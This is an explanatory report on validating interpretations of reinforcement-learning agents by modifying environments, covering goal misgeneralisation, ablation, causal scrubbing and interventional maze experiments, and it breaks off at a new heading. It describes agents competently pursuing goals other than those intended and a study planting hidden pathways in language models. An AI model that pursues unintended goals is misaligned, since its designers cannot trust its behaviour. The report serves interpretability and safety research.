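# Validating interpretations of reinforcement-learning agents by modifying the environment to produce predicted behaviour

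## What is an account of what an agent pursues, and why does it need testing?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives observations of some world, chooses actions, and receives a numerical reward when the outcome is one its designers wanted. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it receives more reward. Most modern agents are neural networks, whose numerical settings are learned in training, so nobody writes down the rule by which the agent chooses. Anyone who wants to know the rule has to work it out afterwards from the agent's behaviour or its internal numbers.

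Researchers who interpret a reinforcement-learning agent often end up with a claim about what it pursues, such as "this agent goes after the coin". Such a claim is easy to get wrong, and people rely on it to predict what the agent will do in new environments. One way to test it is to change the environment without changing the agent. Researchers work out a situation in which, if the claim is right, the agent should do something that other explanations don't predict. They then build that situation and run the agent in it.

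### Observation, action and reward

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a simple maze task. The agent stands in a maze of eight squares by eight that contains a goal object, such as a red cross. At each step it receives an observation, here a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels, and outputs an action (up, down, left or right). The step that reaches the object brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one attempt at one maze. All other steps bring a reward of −0.1, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the object. The next episode uses a new maze.

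The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action, given an observation. If the cross lies one open square to the right, a well-trained policy might assign 0.94 to "right" and 0.02 to each of the other moves. Some agents also have a memory. In the general scheme that Murphy (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent updates an internal state after each observation, and the policy bases its probabilities on that state.

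A reward is a score for a single step. A value function takes the long view: it gives the total reward to expect from some situation onwards if the agent keeps acting by its policy. In symbols, for a policy $\pi$ and a starting state $s_0$,

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over whatever chance might bring. Suppose the agent is six steps from the red cross and walks straight there. Five steps cost 0.1 each and the sixth earns 1, so the value is 0.5. From two steps away it is 0.9. An agent that never finds the cross finishes on −20.

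Many training methods produce both a policy and an estimate of the value function. The estimate helps improve the policy during training, but afterwards the policy alone picks the actions. The two can even favour different things, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with an agent trained to collect a coin. So a researcher who infers a goal from the value estimate does not yet know what the policy will do.

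Reward, too, shapes the agent during training. Once training ends and the network is fixed, the maze agent's only input is pictures. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual view, that a reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". This fairly describes what the designers asked for, but whether the trained policy heads for the thing that earned the reward is an empirical question.

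### Inside the network

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by stored weights, adds them up and passes the results on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. An activation is one of the numbers the network computes along the way, and it changes with the input.

Agents that work from pictures usually have convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, a patch of weights a few pixels wide, across the picture and computes one number at each position. The resulting grid of numbers is a channel. A filter whose weights favour red produces a channel with high activations where the picture is red and low ones elsewhere, so the channel is a rough map of redness. Later layers slide their own filters over these maps, and their channels can respond to more complicated things, such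 as a cross. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that has 128 channels of 16 by 16 at one point about halfway through, which makes 32,768 activations for a single picture.

### From a summary to an account

An account of a maze agent is a claim about what it pursues, or how it chooses, that is definite enough to predict what it will do in a maze nobody has built yet. "The agent goes to the red cross, wherever the cross is" is an account, and the agent's behaviour in a single maze could contradict it. A report that the agent reached the red cross in 98 mazes out of 100 only summarises past behaviour. It stays true whatever the agent does next, so it predicts nothing by itself.

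A mechanistic account also covers the inside of the network. The researcher names an internal quantity and explains what it represents and how it leads to action. In an invented example, channel 12 has high activation at the square where the cross is, and later layers raise the probability of whichever move shortens the path to that square. Mini and colleagues gave a real account of this kind when they identified eleven channels that track the position of a piece of cheese.

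Any part of such an account can be wrong. Channel 12 may respond to red things in general, not just the cross. It may track the cross but have no influence on the agent's moves. Or the researcher may be right about channel 12 but have missed other parts of the network that do the same job or a competing one. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put this incompleteness first among the limits of mechanistic analysis, since finding one real causal pathway does not show that it is the only one.

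Barez and colleagues use "mechanistic" for work that examines a network's activations and weights. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) uses it more broadly, for any explanation by cause and effect. That includes the claim that an agent prefers green apples to red ones, which a researcher can test without examining the network's internals. In this report, "mechanistic" has the narrower sense, so the apple claim is an account of what the agent pursues but not a mechanistic one.

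### Why success in training does not settle it

If Brown and Young's maze were changed so that the red cross always sat in the top right corner, an agent that goes to the cross and an agent that goes to that corner regardless of the cross would both take the shortest path there. From six steps away, both would earn 0.5. If their policies make the same moves in every training maze, they earn the same reward, and testing them in more mazes of this sort won't distinguish them. The agent might also be heading for anything red, or for anything shaped like a cross. These claims are rival accounts because they all fit the behaviour so far equally well.

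Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call this situation goal-environment ambiguity in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective $U$ and another objective $\tilde{U}$ if, under every distribution of situations available in training, exactly the same policies are best for both. Touching the cross and reaching the corner fit this definition. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training procedure may produce any agent that does as well as possible in training, and $\tilde{U}$ diverges sharply from $U$ somewhere outside training, then the procedure may produce an agent that optimises $\tilde{U}$ there.

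That result shows only what may happen. Real training procedures do not pick at random from all the agents that would score well. They favour some of them, and it would be useful to know which. Langosco and colleagues expect them to favour whatever is easier to learn, for example because it depends on a simpler feature of the picture. This is plausible but rather hard to apply in advance. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem, which matched in colour, in 89% of the runs where it had a free choice. Brown and Young, whose agents also learned from pictures of mazes, found that shape tended to count for more than colour. The two set-ups differ in many ways, so the findings do not contradict each other, but nobody could have predicted either one from the training reward.

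Once the cross and the corner are in different places, the agent may show goal misgeneralisation, which means that in new situations it competently pursues something other than what the designers meant training to teach. Langosco and colleagues call the reward that the designers set the "intended objective" and the reward that the agent now appears to optimise the "behavioural objective". Goal misgeneralisation differs from ordinary breakdown because the agent remains competent. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its picture upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary failure of ability. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept losing reward. The training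 reward had been correct throughout, so a badly written reward did not cause the failure.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of doing the intended thing in the new situation. They do not require the network to represent a goal. They define a goal as a task that the agent's behaviour can be seen as solving, and several goals may fit the same behaviour. Under this definition, "the agent pursues the corner" is a claim only about behaviour and leaves open what happens inside the network.

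Agents can behave consistently in unfamiliar environments, so an account of what they pursue has something to describe. Brown and Young put their agents in mazes with pairs of objects, most of which had never appeared together in training. They used some of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although nothing in training had required this consistency.

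### Watching, editing and changing the world

Watching the agent is the easiest way to get evidence, and sometimes it is enough. If the cross is away from the corner in a few training mazes, those mazes will show which one the agent goes to. If the cross is always in the corner, watching can't show which one the agent is pursuing. Déletang and colleagues describe a subtler case. An agent that must remember something can store it in its own memory or, in effect, in the world, for instance by where it stands. They hold that watching alone cannot distinguish these, because the behaviour is the same until somebody intervenes.

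A researcher can interfere with the network through an internal edit, which is any change to its activations or weights. For example, they might set channel 12 to zero everywhere and see whether the agent still finds the cross. Removing or replacing part of the computation like this is called ablation. They might instead replace the channel's activations with those the network computes for another maze, which is called resampling. Unlike watching the agent, internal edits can show that a part of the network influences its moves. But they require access to the network's internals, and the resulting behaviour is that of an altered network.

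One can also test an account by changing the environment, which leaves every weight and every step of the computation as it was but changes what the agent encounters. For example, if the cross is at the bottom left and the top right corner is empty, "goes to the cross" and "goes to the corner" predict different paths. An environment in which rival accounts predict different behaviour is a discriminating environment. This method has limits too. As Barez and colleagues stress, two networks can behave identically and compute quite different things, so a path through a maze doesn't by itself show that channel 12 was responsible for it. Somebody also has to think of the rival account before building a maze to test it.

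According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), such experiments could in principle reveal an agent's goal if the observer can see everything relevant and freely design environments, and if the agent maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. Real agents do not meet the last two conditions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists how to judge an explanation by its power to predict behaviour as a problem the field still has to work out.

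### The test

The method examined in the following sections starts from an account of what the agent pursues, often one that came from inspecting channels. The researcher designs an environment in which this account predicts a particular behaviour and at least one rival account predicts a different one. The researcher writes the predictions down before the run, because afterwards it is easy to find a story for almost any path. The researcher then runs the unmodified agent in the new environment, enough times that the result does not depend on luck, and compares its behaviour with what each account predicted. If the maze agent walks past the cross to the empty corner, that counts against "goes to the cross", however closely channel 12 seemed to follow the cross. If it walks to the cross, that counts against the corner account but is still consistent with "goes to anything red", which has to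 be tested in another maze, perhaps one with a blue cross and a red ring.

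## What can ablation show, and what does it leave open?

A researcher who suspects that channel 12 steers the maze agent to the red cross will often start with the quickest test, which is to disable the channel (ablation). This needs no new mazes, because the researcher runs the altered agent on the same inputs as before and sees what gets worse. But the researcher usually has a broader question in mind than the result can answer.

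### Four ways to remove a signal

Suppose the channel has one value for each of the maze's 64 squares, with 8 at the square with the cross and 0 at the other 63. Over many mazes, the cross appears in every square equally often.

Zero ablation sets all 64 values to 0 in every maze. Mean ablation sets each value to its average over many mazes, here 8/64 or 0.125, so the later layers receive the same small value at every square instead of a large value at one. Resampling replaces the values with those the channel had in another maze. There is still one large value, but it is nearly always at the wrong square, so an agent that steers by it should walk to the wrong place.

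All three methods change one channel and leave the picture, the weights and the other channels in the same layer alone. The later layers then recompute their activations from the altered channel and the unaltered ones. The methods differ in how much of the channel they preserve. Zero ablation preserves nothing, while mean ablation preserves the usual level but removes all the variation. Resampling preserves the level, the variation and the single bright spot, and breaks only the link between the spot and the current maze.

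Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling because people who say that a channel doesn't matter usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the current input, not that the network would run equally well without it. For example, a later layer might need the channel's average level as a constant offset. Zero ablation would then disrupt that layer even if the spot's position made no difference.

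The fourth method, projection, is for signals that a network spreads over several channels. Take the activations at one position of the grid and write them as a vector, with one number per channel. The signal is then a direction $v$ in that space, and the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\|v\|^2}$$

removes it, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and $\|v\|$ is the length of $v$. With two channels and $v = (2, 1)$, the squared length is 5 and

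$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the activation $(3, 4)$ by $P$ gives $(0.6 - 1.6,\ -1.2 + 3.2) = (-1, 2)$. The activation $(1, 3)$, which differs from $(3, 4)$ by exactly $v$, also maps to $(-1, 2)$, so the later layers receive the same numbers for both. The projection leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. If $v$ is $(1, 0)$, the projection sets the first channel to zero, so zero ablation of one channel is a special case.

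### What a drop in performance supports

Suppose the unedited agent reaches the cross in 98 of 100 mazes, but in only 40 after zero ablation of channel 12. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as the fraction of performance lost, which here is 1 − 40/98, or about 0.59. So the agent's success in these mazes depended on something about that channel.

The drop in performance is only a rough measure of how much the network depended on the removed part. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists three choices that affect the result and that researchers often leave implicit: the replacement value, the measure of performance and the set of inputs that supplies the replacements. Almost any damage can also make a network perform worse, so researchers need to compare the drop with the drop from removing other parts of the same size.

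Even a comparison with random components may not be enough. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used automatic methods to pick out the large components that mattered to five language models on each of six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice questions. For most tasks, removing these components hurt accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and type, but removing the components picked for a different task hurt about as much. The average difference between removing a task's own components and another task's was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one selection method and 5.4 with another. Much of what the methods picked out was general machinery that the models needed for nearly everything. When Li and Subramani repeated the work with individual neurons, accuracy on each task did fall far more when they removed that task's own neurons, though few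 of those neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

Ablation could mislead a researcher in the same way with the maze agent. Ablating a channel that marks walls would cause a large drop in performance, because an agent that keeps bumping into walls won't reach the cross, the corner, or anything else. The drop would show that the agent needs the channel to get around, but not where it is trying to go.

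A drop also doesn't show what the channel represents. If channel 12 responds to anything red, and the cross is the only red thing in the test mazes, ablation has the same effect as if the channel responded only to crosses. The result may also not hold in other mazes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about language models, where a feature may be necessary under the tested conditions while another compensates for its loss on different inputs.

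### Blinding a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws

The best-documented case in a game-playing agent comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a side-scrolling level. It earns a fixed reward for collecting the coin at the end. It must avoid stationary buzzsaws, enemies that move left and right, and lava at the bottom of chasms. It can move past boxes or land on them. A program generates each level at random, so the agent can't succeed by memorising routes.

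In 2020, a team trained a convolutional network on this game for around 2 billion time steps. The network receives a single 64-by-64-pixel image and outputs a probability for each of nine actions, along with an estimate of the value function. It has no memory, so the game shows the agent's speed in a corner of the image. The team used attribution, which estimates how much each activation contributes to an output, to find a direction in the third of the five convolutional layers that appeared to detect buzzsaws.

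They then removed the buzzsaw component by multiplying the next layer's weights by the projection matrix $P$. That layer then computed its output as if the component were absent. The layer being edited out of has 32 channels, so $v$ was a list of 32 numbers. Nearly all of $v$ lay in a single channel, so the edit nearly disconnected that channel. They made a second edited network in the same way for enemies moving left.

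The team ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had collided with whenever it failed. They also ran the unedited network in a version of the game with invisible but equally deadly buzzsaws.

| Network | Buzzsaws | Failed on a buzzsaw | Failed on an enemy moving left | Failed on an enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | visible | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
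| Edited for buzzsaws | visible | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited for enemies moving left | visible | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original | invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit produced a very clean ablation result. Buzzsaw failures rose from 37 levels to 1,276, while other kinds of failure barely changed. This answers the worry that the edit damaged general machinery, because an agent with impaired jumping would also have run into enemies more often. The edit for enemies moving left was slightly less clean, since failures on enemies moving right also rose, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

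The last row shows that the edit removed only part of the network's ability to detect buzzsaws, which the first two rows alone could not show. Making buzzsaws invisible added 32.20 − 0.37 = 31.83 percentage points of buzzsaw failures. The edit added 12.76 − 0.37 = 12.39 points, which is 12.39/31.83, or about 39%, of that effect.

When the buzzsaws are invisible, no detector in the network can respond to them. After the edit, the buzzsaws are still in the image, but the team has blocked one route by which they could influence the agent's moves. If that had been the only route, the edited agent should have hit buzzsaws about as often as the original agent did when it couldn't see them. It hit them far less often, so some other part of the network must still have been detecting them, as the team also concluded. The team briefly tried repeating the edit, but could not get past around 50% blindness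 by this measure without harming the agent's other abilities.

The 39% is a share of the extra failures. It doesn't measure the share of the network's information about buzzsaws, because an agent that detects a buzzsaw weakly or late may still clear it. The comparison is still fair in the respects that matter, since it uses the same network and the same game. Changing the environment corrected a conclusion about the inside of the network by providing a measured ceiling for the ablation's effect, which further ablation could not have done.

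Neither experiment tests whether this agent pursues the coin. An agent that goes after coins has to avoid buzzsaws, and so does one that just runs to the right. Both would fail more often after the edit or with invisible buzzsaws.

### Spare parts and counterweights

The leftover buzzsaw detectors are a case of redundancy, where several parts of a network carry the same information. This can completely hide a part's influence from ablation. Suppose two channels each add 2 to a score when the cross is on the right and −3 when it is on the left, and the agent moves right if the total is positive. In a maze with the cross on the right, zeroing either channel leaves a total of 2, so the agent still goes right, and testing the channels one at a time shows no effect on its decision. If a researcher instead resamples one channel from a left-hand maze, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1 and the agent goes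 left. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs networks in which swapping any single carrier of the signal flips the decision but ablating it does not.

In that construction, the rest of the network does not react to the ablation. In language models, however, several teams have reported that when they ablate one component, later components change their output and partly make up for the loss. Some researchers call this the Hydra effect. If it happens, the ablated component looks less important than it was, because the ablation measures its effect only after later components have partly compensated.

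Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a duller explanation, and their evidence for it is good. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail, and asked for a verdict of "true" or "false". In each model, one or two neurons carried over half of the preference for the right answer. Instead of deleting this core signal, the team turned it down in steps. They write the strength of the signal as $\lambda$, which is 1 in the untouched model, 0 when the neuron no longer separates true from false, and −1 when it has the value it would have had for the opposite statement. The contribution of a later part $r$ to the right verdict then followed a nearly straight line,

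$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is a constant and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. Take a part with a constant of 1 and a slope of −3. In the untouched model it contributes −2, so it pushes against the right answer. With the core signal gone it contributes 1 and appears to have come to the rescue. Yet nothing has switched on. The part was a counterweight all along, and the ablation removed what it was pulling against.

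Of the 81 later parts that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Rushing and Nanda had earlier concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues think it does have a single mechanism, but they tested this mainly on one task with a one-word answer. Whether game-playing networks contain counterweights is an open question. On either view, a small drop after ablation is weak evidence that a part is unimportant. Barez and colleagues add that redundant pathways make it hard to show that even the parts that contribute most are strictly necessary.

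### Activations the network never produces by itself

The same experiments show that "removal" can be a misleading word for setting a neuron to 0. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false partner, so the neutral point is halfway between them, at 5. Setting the neuron to 0 pushes it past the false value, to five times as far from neutral as the false statement's own activation. For a pair with activations of 8 and 2, the same edit goes only about 1.7 times as far. The researcher therefore unintentionally applies an edit whose relative strength varies from input to input.

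Resampling avoids the most obvious version of this, since the network does compute the new values, but it can still create combinations that never occur. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in which the activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the disc's edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc, where no input of that class falls. They found similar departures in practice with three common ways of editing activations.

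Ablation can produce an activation unlike those that normally occur in the network. Often this does no harm, because the direction of the change has no effect on the later layers. But the unusual activation may trigger some computation that never runs otherwise. The edited network may then behave just as the researcher's account predicts, for a reason unrelated to how the unedited network works.

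Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models behaved as before, and the researchers could switch the pathways off to see which edits had depended on them. They then ran a standard search for an internal direction that controls whether the model continues with "he" or "she". In models with the more detectable kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the search's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. Measuring how close an edited activation was to the nearest natural ones did not help identify these cases.

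Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often it does. In unmodified versions of three of the models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on individual units outside their normal range. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits on a grammar task did, though Liu and Chen had deliberately kept that search away from the genuine signal. The low figures suggest that ordinary edits in unmodified models seldom succeed by pushing units out of range, but the check can miss accidental successes in which every unit stays within its normal range.

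The CoinRun edit looks fairly safe by this standard. Disconnecting one channel gives the next layer roughly the input it would receive if that channel were inactive, which presumably happens whenever no buzzsaw is in view. The earlier two-channel projection is more suspect because it produced an activation of −1. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so their later layers would never have received such a value in training.

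### Causal scrubbing

In ordinary ablation, researchers disable the part of a model that is important according to their explanation and check whether performance drops. In causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced, they instead scramble everything that should be unimportant if the explanation is right and check that performance stays the same. The method was meant to provide a standard test in place of each researcher's own judgement of whether an explanation was good enough.

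The researcher first writes the account as a diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the network. Suppose the account of the maze agent is that channel 12 encodes the square where the cross is, other channels encode the walls, and nothing else affects the route. The researcher picks a maze and, working backwards from the agent's action, replaces channel 12's activations with those from a random maze that has the cross in the same square, whatever its walls. The wall channels get activations from another maze with the same walls, and everything else gets activations from mazes picked at random. If the account also explains how channel 12 gets its values, the researcher makes the same kind of replacement at each step of that explanation. If the account is accurate, the agent should choose its moves about as well as before with all these replacements made at once.

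Redwood Research applied this demanding test to a small network that judges whether a string of brackets balances. On a scale where 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled, an account with three claims recovered 72%. Leaving out either of its two more detailed claims raised the score, to 84% or 88%, because a vaguer account permits fewer swaps. The team also tested an account of how a two-layer language model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Their first, simple version recovered 35%, and a version that allowed information to flow along more paths recovered 86%.

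Buck Shlegeris, a member of the team, later admitted to being confused about how to interpret scores such as the 72%. Shlegeris also wrote that the main contribution had been negative results about interpretability, and that the team abandoned the field a few months later.

A false interpretation can also score highly, as a small example in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows. A model receives two bits and should output 1 if they differ, but it just repeats the first bit, so it is right half the time. Someone proposes that it repeats the second bit. Causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and picks the first at random. The model is still right half the time, so the false interpretation gets a perfect score. The scrubbed model does better on some inputs and worse on others, but these changes cancel out in the average. Checking inputs one by one would have revealed them.

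The researcher's freedom to choose which parts of the network match which steps of the algorithm also weakens tests that swap activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a related test in which the researcher may first transform the activations with a learned function. They proved, under fairly weak assumptions, that if the function can be as complicated as the researcher likes, any network can pass as an implementation of any algorithm. In one experiment, untrained language models with random weights passed perfectly.

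The most serious limit on using ablation to test what an agent pursues is that the results depend on the available inputs. Causal scrubbing can only use activations from the inputs in its dataset, and Redwood Research acknowledges that it cannot separate two features that always occur together there. For example, if the cross is always in the top right corner of the maze, channel 12 always has its 8 at the same square. Resampling then replaces the channel with an identical copy, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Zero ablation may well stop the agent, but it would do so whether the channel marks the cross or the corner. Distinguishing the two requires activations from mazes with the cross somewhere else.

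## How does a change to the environment tell rival accounts apart?

Once a researcher moves the cross out of the corner, whichever way the agent walks will be evidence against one of the two accounts. People often run tests like this informally. A little causal theory explains why one such maze can be stronger evidence than hundreds of ordinary ones, and when moving the cross wouldn't help distinguish the accounts.

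### Replacing one equation

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level depends on the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. Intervening on the flame means setting it in a way that bypasses the knob and the igniter, such as pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match. In the model, an intervention that sets the flame to low replaces the flame's equation with "flame = low" and leaves every other equation unchanged. If the knob is on high, it stays on high, but the meat comes out rare.

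The notation for this is the do-operator, as in do(flame = low), which distinguishes setting a value from observing it. Someone who sees a low flame can infer that the knob is probably on low, but someone who sets the flame to low learns nothing about the knob, because the flame no longer depends on it.

Déletang and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent in its environment, with four equations that repeat at every time step $t$:

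$$w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \omega) \qquad o_t = O(w_t, \omega)$$

$$m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t, \omega) \qquad a_t = A(m_t, \omega)$$

Here $w$ is the state of the world, $o$ the observation, $m$ the agent's memory and $a$ its action. The seed $\omega$ stands for everything that depends on chance. With the same seed the run repeats exactly, so a researcher can rewind it, change one thing and continue from there.

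The functions $W$ and $O$ belong to the environment, while $M$ and $A$ belong to the agent. Moving the cross changes $w$. Making the buzzsaws invisible in the CoinRun study changed only $O$. Ablation changes $M$ or $A$. "Leaving the agent as it is" therefore means exactly that $M$ and $A$ remain the same functions, although they produce different values because they receive different inputs.

### Grass, sand and a pill

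The simplest of the six experiments by Déletang and colleagues uses a T-shaped maze with a floor of either sand or grass. The agent walks up the stem and turns left or right to look for a pill, which brings the reward and lies at one of the two ends. The team trained agent A only on mazes where the floor was sand and the pill was on the left, or the floor was grass and the pill was on the right. They trained agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position. If an analyst who knows nothing about the training runs either agent in the two kinds of maze that agent A trained on, the agent collects the pill nearly every time.

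Write $R$ for the pill's location, $F$ for the floor and $T$ for the end the agent walks to. In these ordinary mazes a third factor, the choice of which maze to use, determines both $R$ and $F$. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder. It means that seeing the pill on the left is also seeing sand, so the probability that the agent goes left, given that the pill is on the left, is an average weighted by the floors that go with a left-hand pill:

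$$P(T{=}\text{left} \mid R{=}\text{left}) = \sum_f P(T{=}\text{left} \mid F{=}f, R{=}\text{left})\, P(F{=}f \mid R{=}\text{left})$$

If the analyst places the pill without regard to the floor, the link between them disappears. The weights become the overall frequencies of the floors:

$$P(T{=}\text{left} \mid \text{do}(R{=}\text{left})) = \sum_f P(T{=}\text{left} \mid F{=}f, R{=}\text{left})\, P(F{=}f)$$

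An agent that responds only to the floor goes left on sand and right on grass. In ordinary mazes, a left-hand pill always comes with sand, so the first formula gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. If the two floors are equally common, the second gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. For an agent that responds only to the pill, both formulas give 1.

The second formula includes a term for grass with the pill on the left, a combination that never occurs in ordinary mazes. No number of ordinary runs could supply it. The team had to build that maze, which they did by picking one of the ordinary mazes at random and then randomly deciding whether to move the pill to the other end. Over 1,000 runs they obtained these estimates:

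| Behaviour | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is on the left, ordinary mazes | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the pill is on the right, ordinary mazes | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Goes left after do(pill on the left) | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right after do(pill on the right) | 0.473 | 0.996 |

Agent A went left with probability 0.536 when the team put the pill on the left, and with probability 1 − 0.473 = 0.527 when they put it on the right. Moving the pill changed its behaviour by less than one percentage point, so its figures near one half don't mean that it was indecisive. For agent B, the same difference is about 99 percentage points.

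The team also set the floor independently of the pill, and the pattern reversed. Agent A went to the end that had gone with that floor in training, with probabilities of 0.996 and 0.987, while agent B stayed close to one half. (The paper's results name the two floors the other way round from its description of the training. This must be a slip, since an agent that turned the wrong way for its floor would have missed the pill in ordinary mazes.)

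Moving the pill was enough to refute "agent A goes to the pill", and an analyst could have done it without suspecting that the floor mattered. To discover that agent A relied on the floor, someone had to think of the floor as a possible cue. Déletang and colleagues say that this was easy to spot in such a bare maze but would often be much harder, and that they don't know how to automate it. They give no confidence intervals, which matters little for a gap between 0.536 and 0.996 but would matter for a small one.

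### Pushing an agent across a corridor

A researcher can also change the environment during a run. In another T-maze, a tile of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor indicated which end held the reward. The agent could see only one tile in each direction, so the cue was out of sight when it had to turn. The team compared an agent whose network had internal memory with one whose network did not. Both went to the correct end in at least 97% of ordinary runs. An agent without internal memory can do this by following the left wall after one cue and the right wall after the other, then turning towards the wall beside it.

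Near the end of the corridor, the team pushed each agent to the opposite wall and let it continue. The agent with internal memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996 after either cue. The agent without it reached the correct end with probability 0.107 after the grass cue and 0.004 after the sand cue.

If the push had merely confused the agent, it should have chosen the correct end about half the time. Instead it went to the wrong end in roughly nine runs out of ten after one cue and in nearly every run after the other, as the account "it turns towards the nearest wall" predicts. The team knew from the second network's design that it could not remember the cue internally, so the experiment also tested whether the method would give the right answer, which it did.

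### How far one run can move the odds

In a third experiment, Déletang and colleagues put two agents, blue and red, in a corridor, where both stepped left or right at the same time. One led, choosing at random, and the other copied it, except that 10% of the time it took a random step. An analyst who starts with a probability of 0.5 that blue leads, and then only watches, stays at 0.5 whatever the agents do, because their joint behaviour is equally likely whether blue or red leads.

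The team then forced red to step left. If blue stepped right, the probability that blue was the leader rose to 0.823. If blue stepped left too, it fell only to 0.361. A step to the right is stronger evidence because blue seldom takes it if red leads, but takes it half the time if blue leads. A step to the left is common whichever one leads.

The same arithmetic applies to accounts of what an agent pursues. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

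$$\text{odds after the run} = \text{odds before the run} \times \frac{P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{account 1})}{P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{account 2})}$$

and the fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The following numbers are illustrative. A researcher has an agent that collects the pill in ordinary mazes, and thinks it nine times as likely to seek pills as to follow the floor. The researcher builds a maze in which the two disagree, with the pill on the left and the floor that used to go with the right. The agent walks to the empty right-hand end. A pill-seeker would do this with a probability of about 0.004, by accident, and a floor-follower with a probability of 0.99. The odds of pill-seeking to floor-following become

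$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{0.004}{0.99} \approx \frac{1}{27.5}$$

so a researcher who began 90% confident in the pill should now be about 96% confident in the floor, after one run.

If the researcher had instead run an ordinary maze and the agent had reached the pill, the odds would have moved only from 9 to about 9.05, because a pill-seeker does this with probability 0.996 and a floor-follower with probability 0.99. It would take more than 900 such successes to shift the odds by as large a factor as the single run in the new maze did. Even then, the whole shift would depend on the assumption that pill-seekers are 0.6 percentage points more reliable, which nobody could know in advance.

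This calculation considers only two accounts. Perhaps the agent does seek pills, but an unfamiliar combination of pill and floor confuses it, and it then picks an end at random. If this third account has a prior probability of 5% and the other two stay at 9 to 1, then after one walk to the empty end, floor-following has a probability of about 77% and the confused pill-seeker about 20%. Ten walks to the empty end in ten runs would push the confused pill-seeker below 0.1%, because random choice has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that result. Repetition helps here because the third account predicts a different frequency from floor-following. To separate floor-following from an account that also predicts the empty end every time, such as "it goes by the colour of the floor and ignores the texture", the researcher would need a different maze, because even a thousand runs in the same one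 would help no more than a single run.

### Predictions that somebody else would bet against

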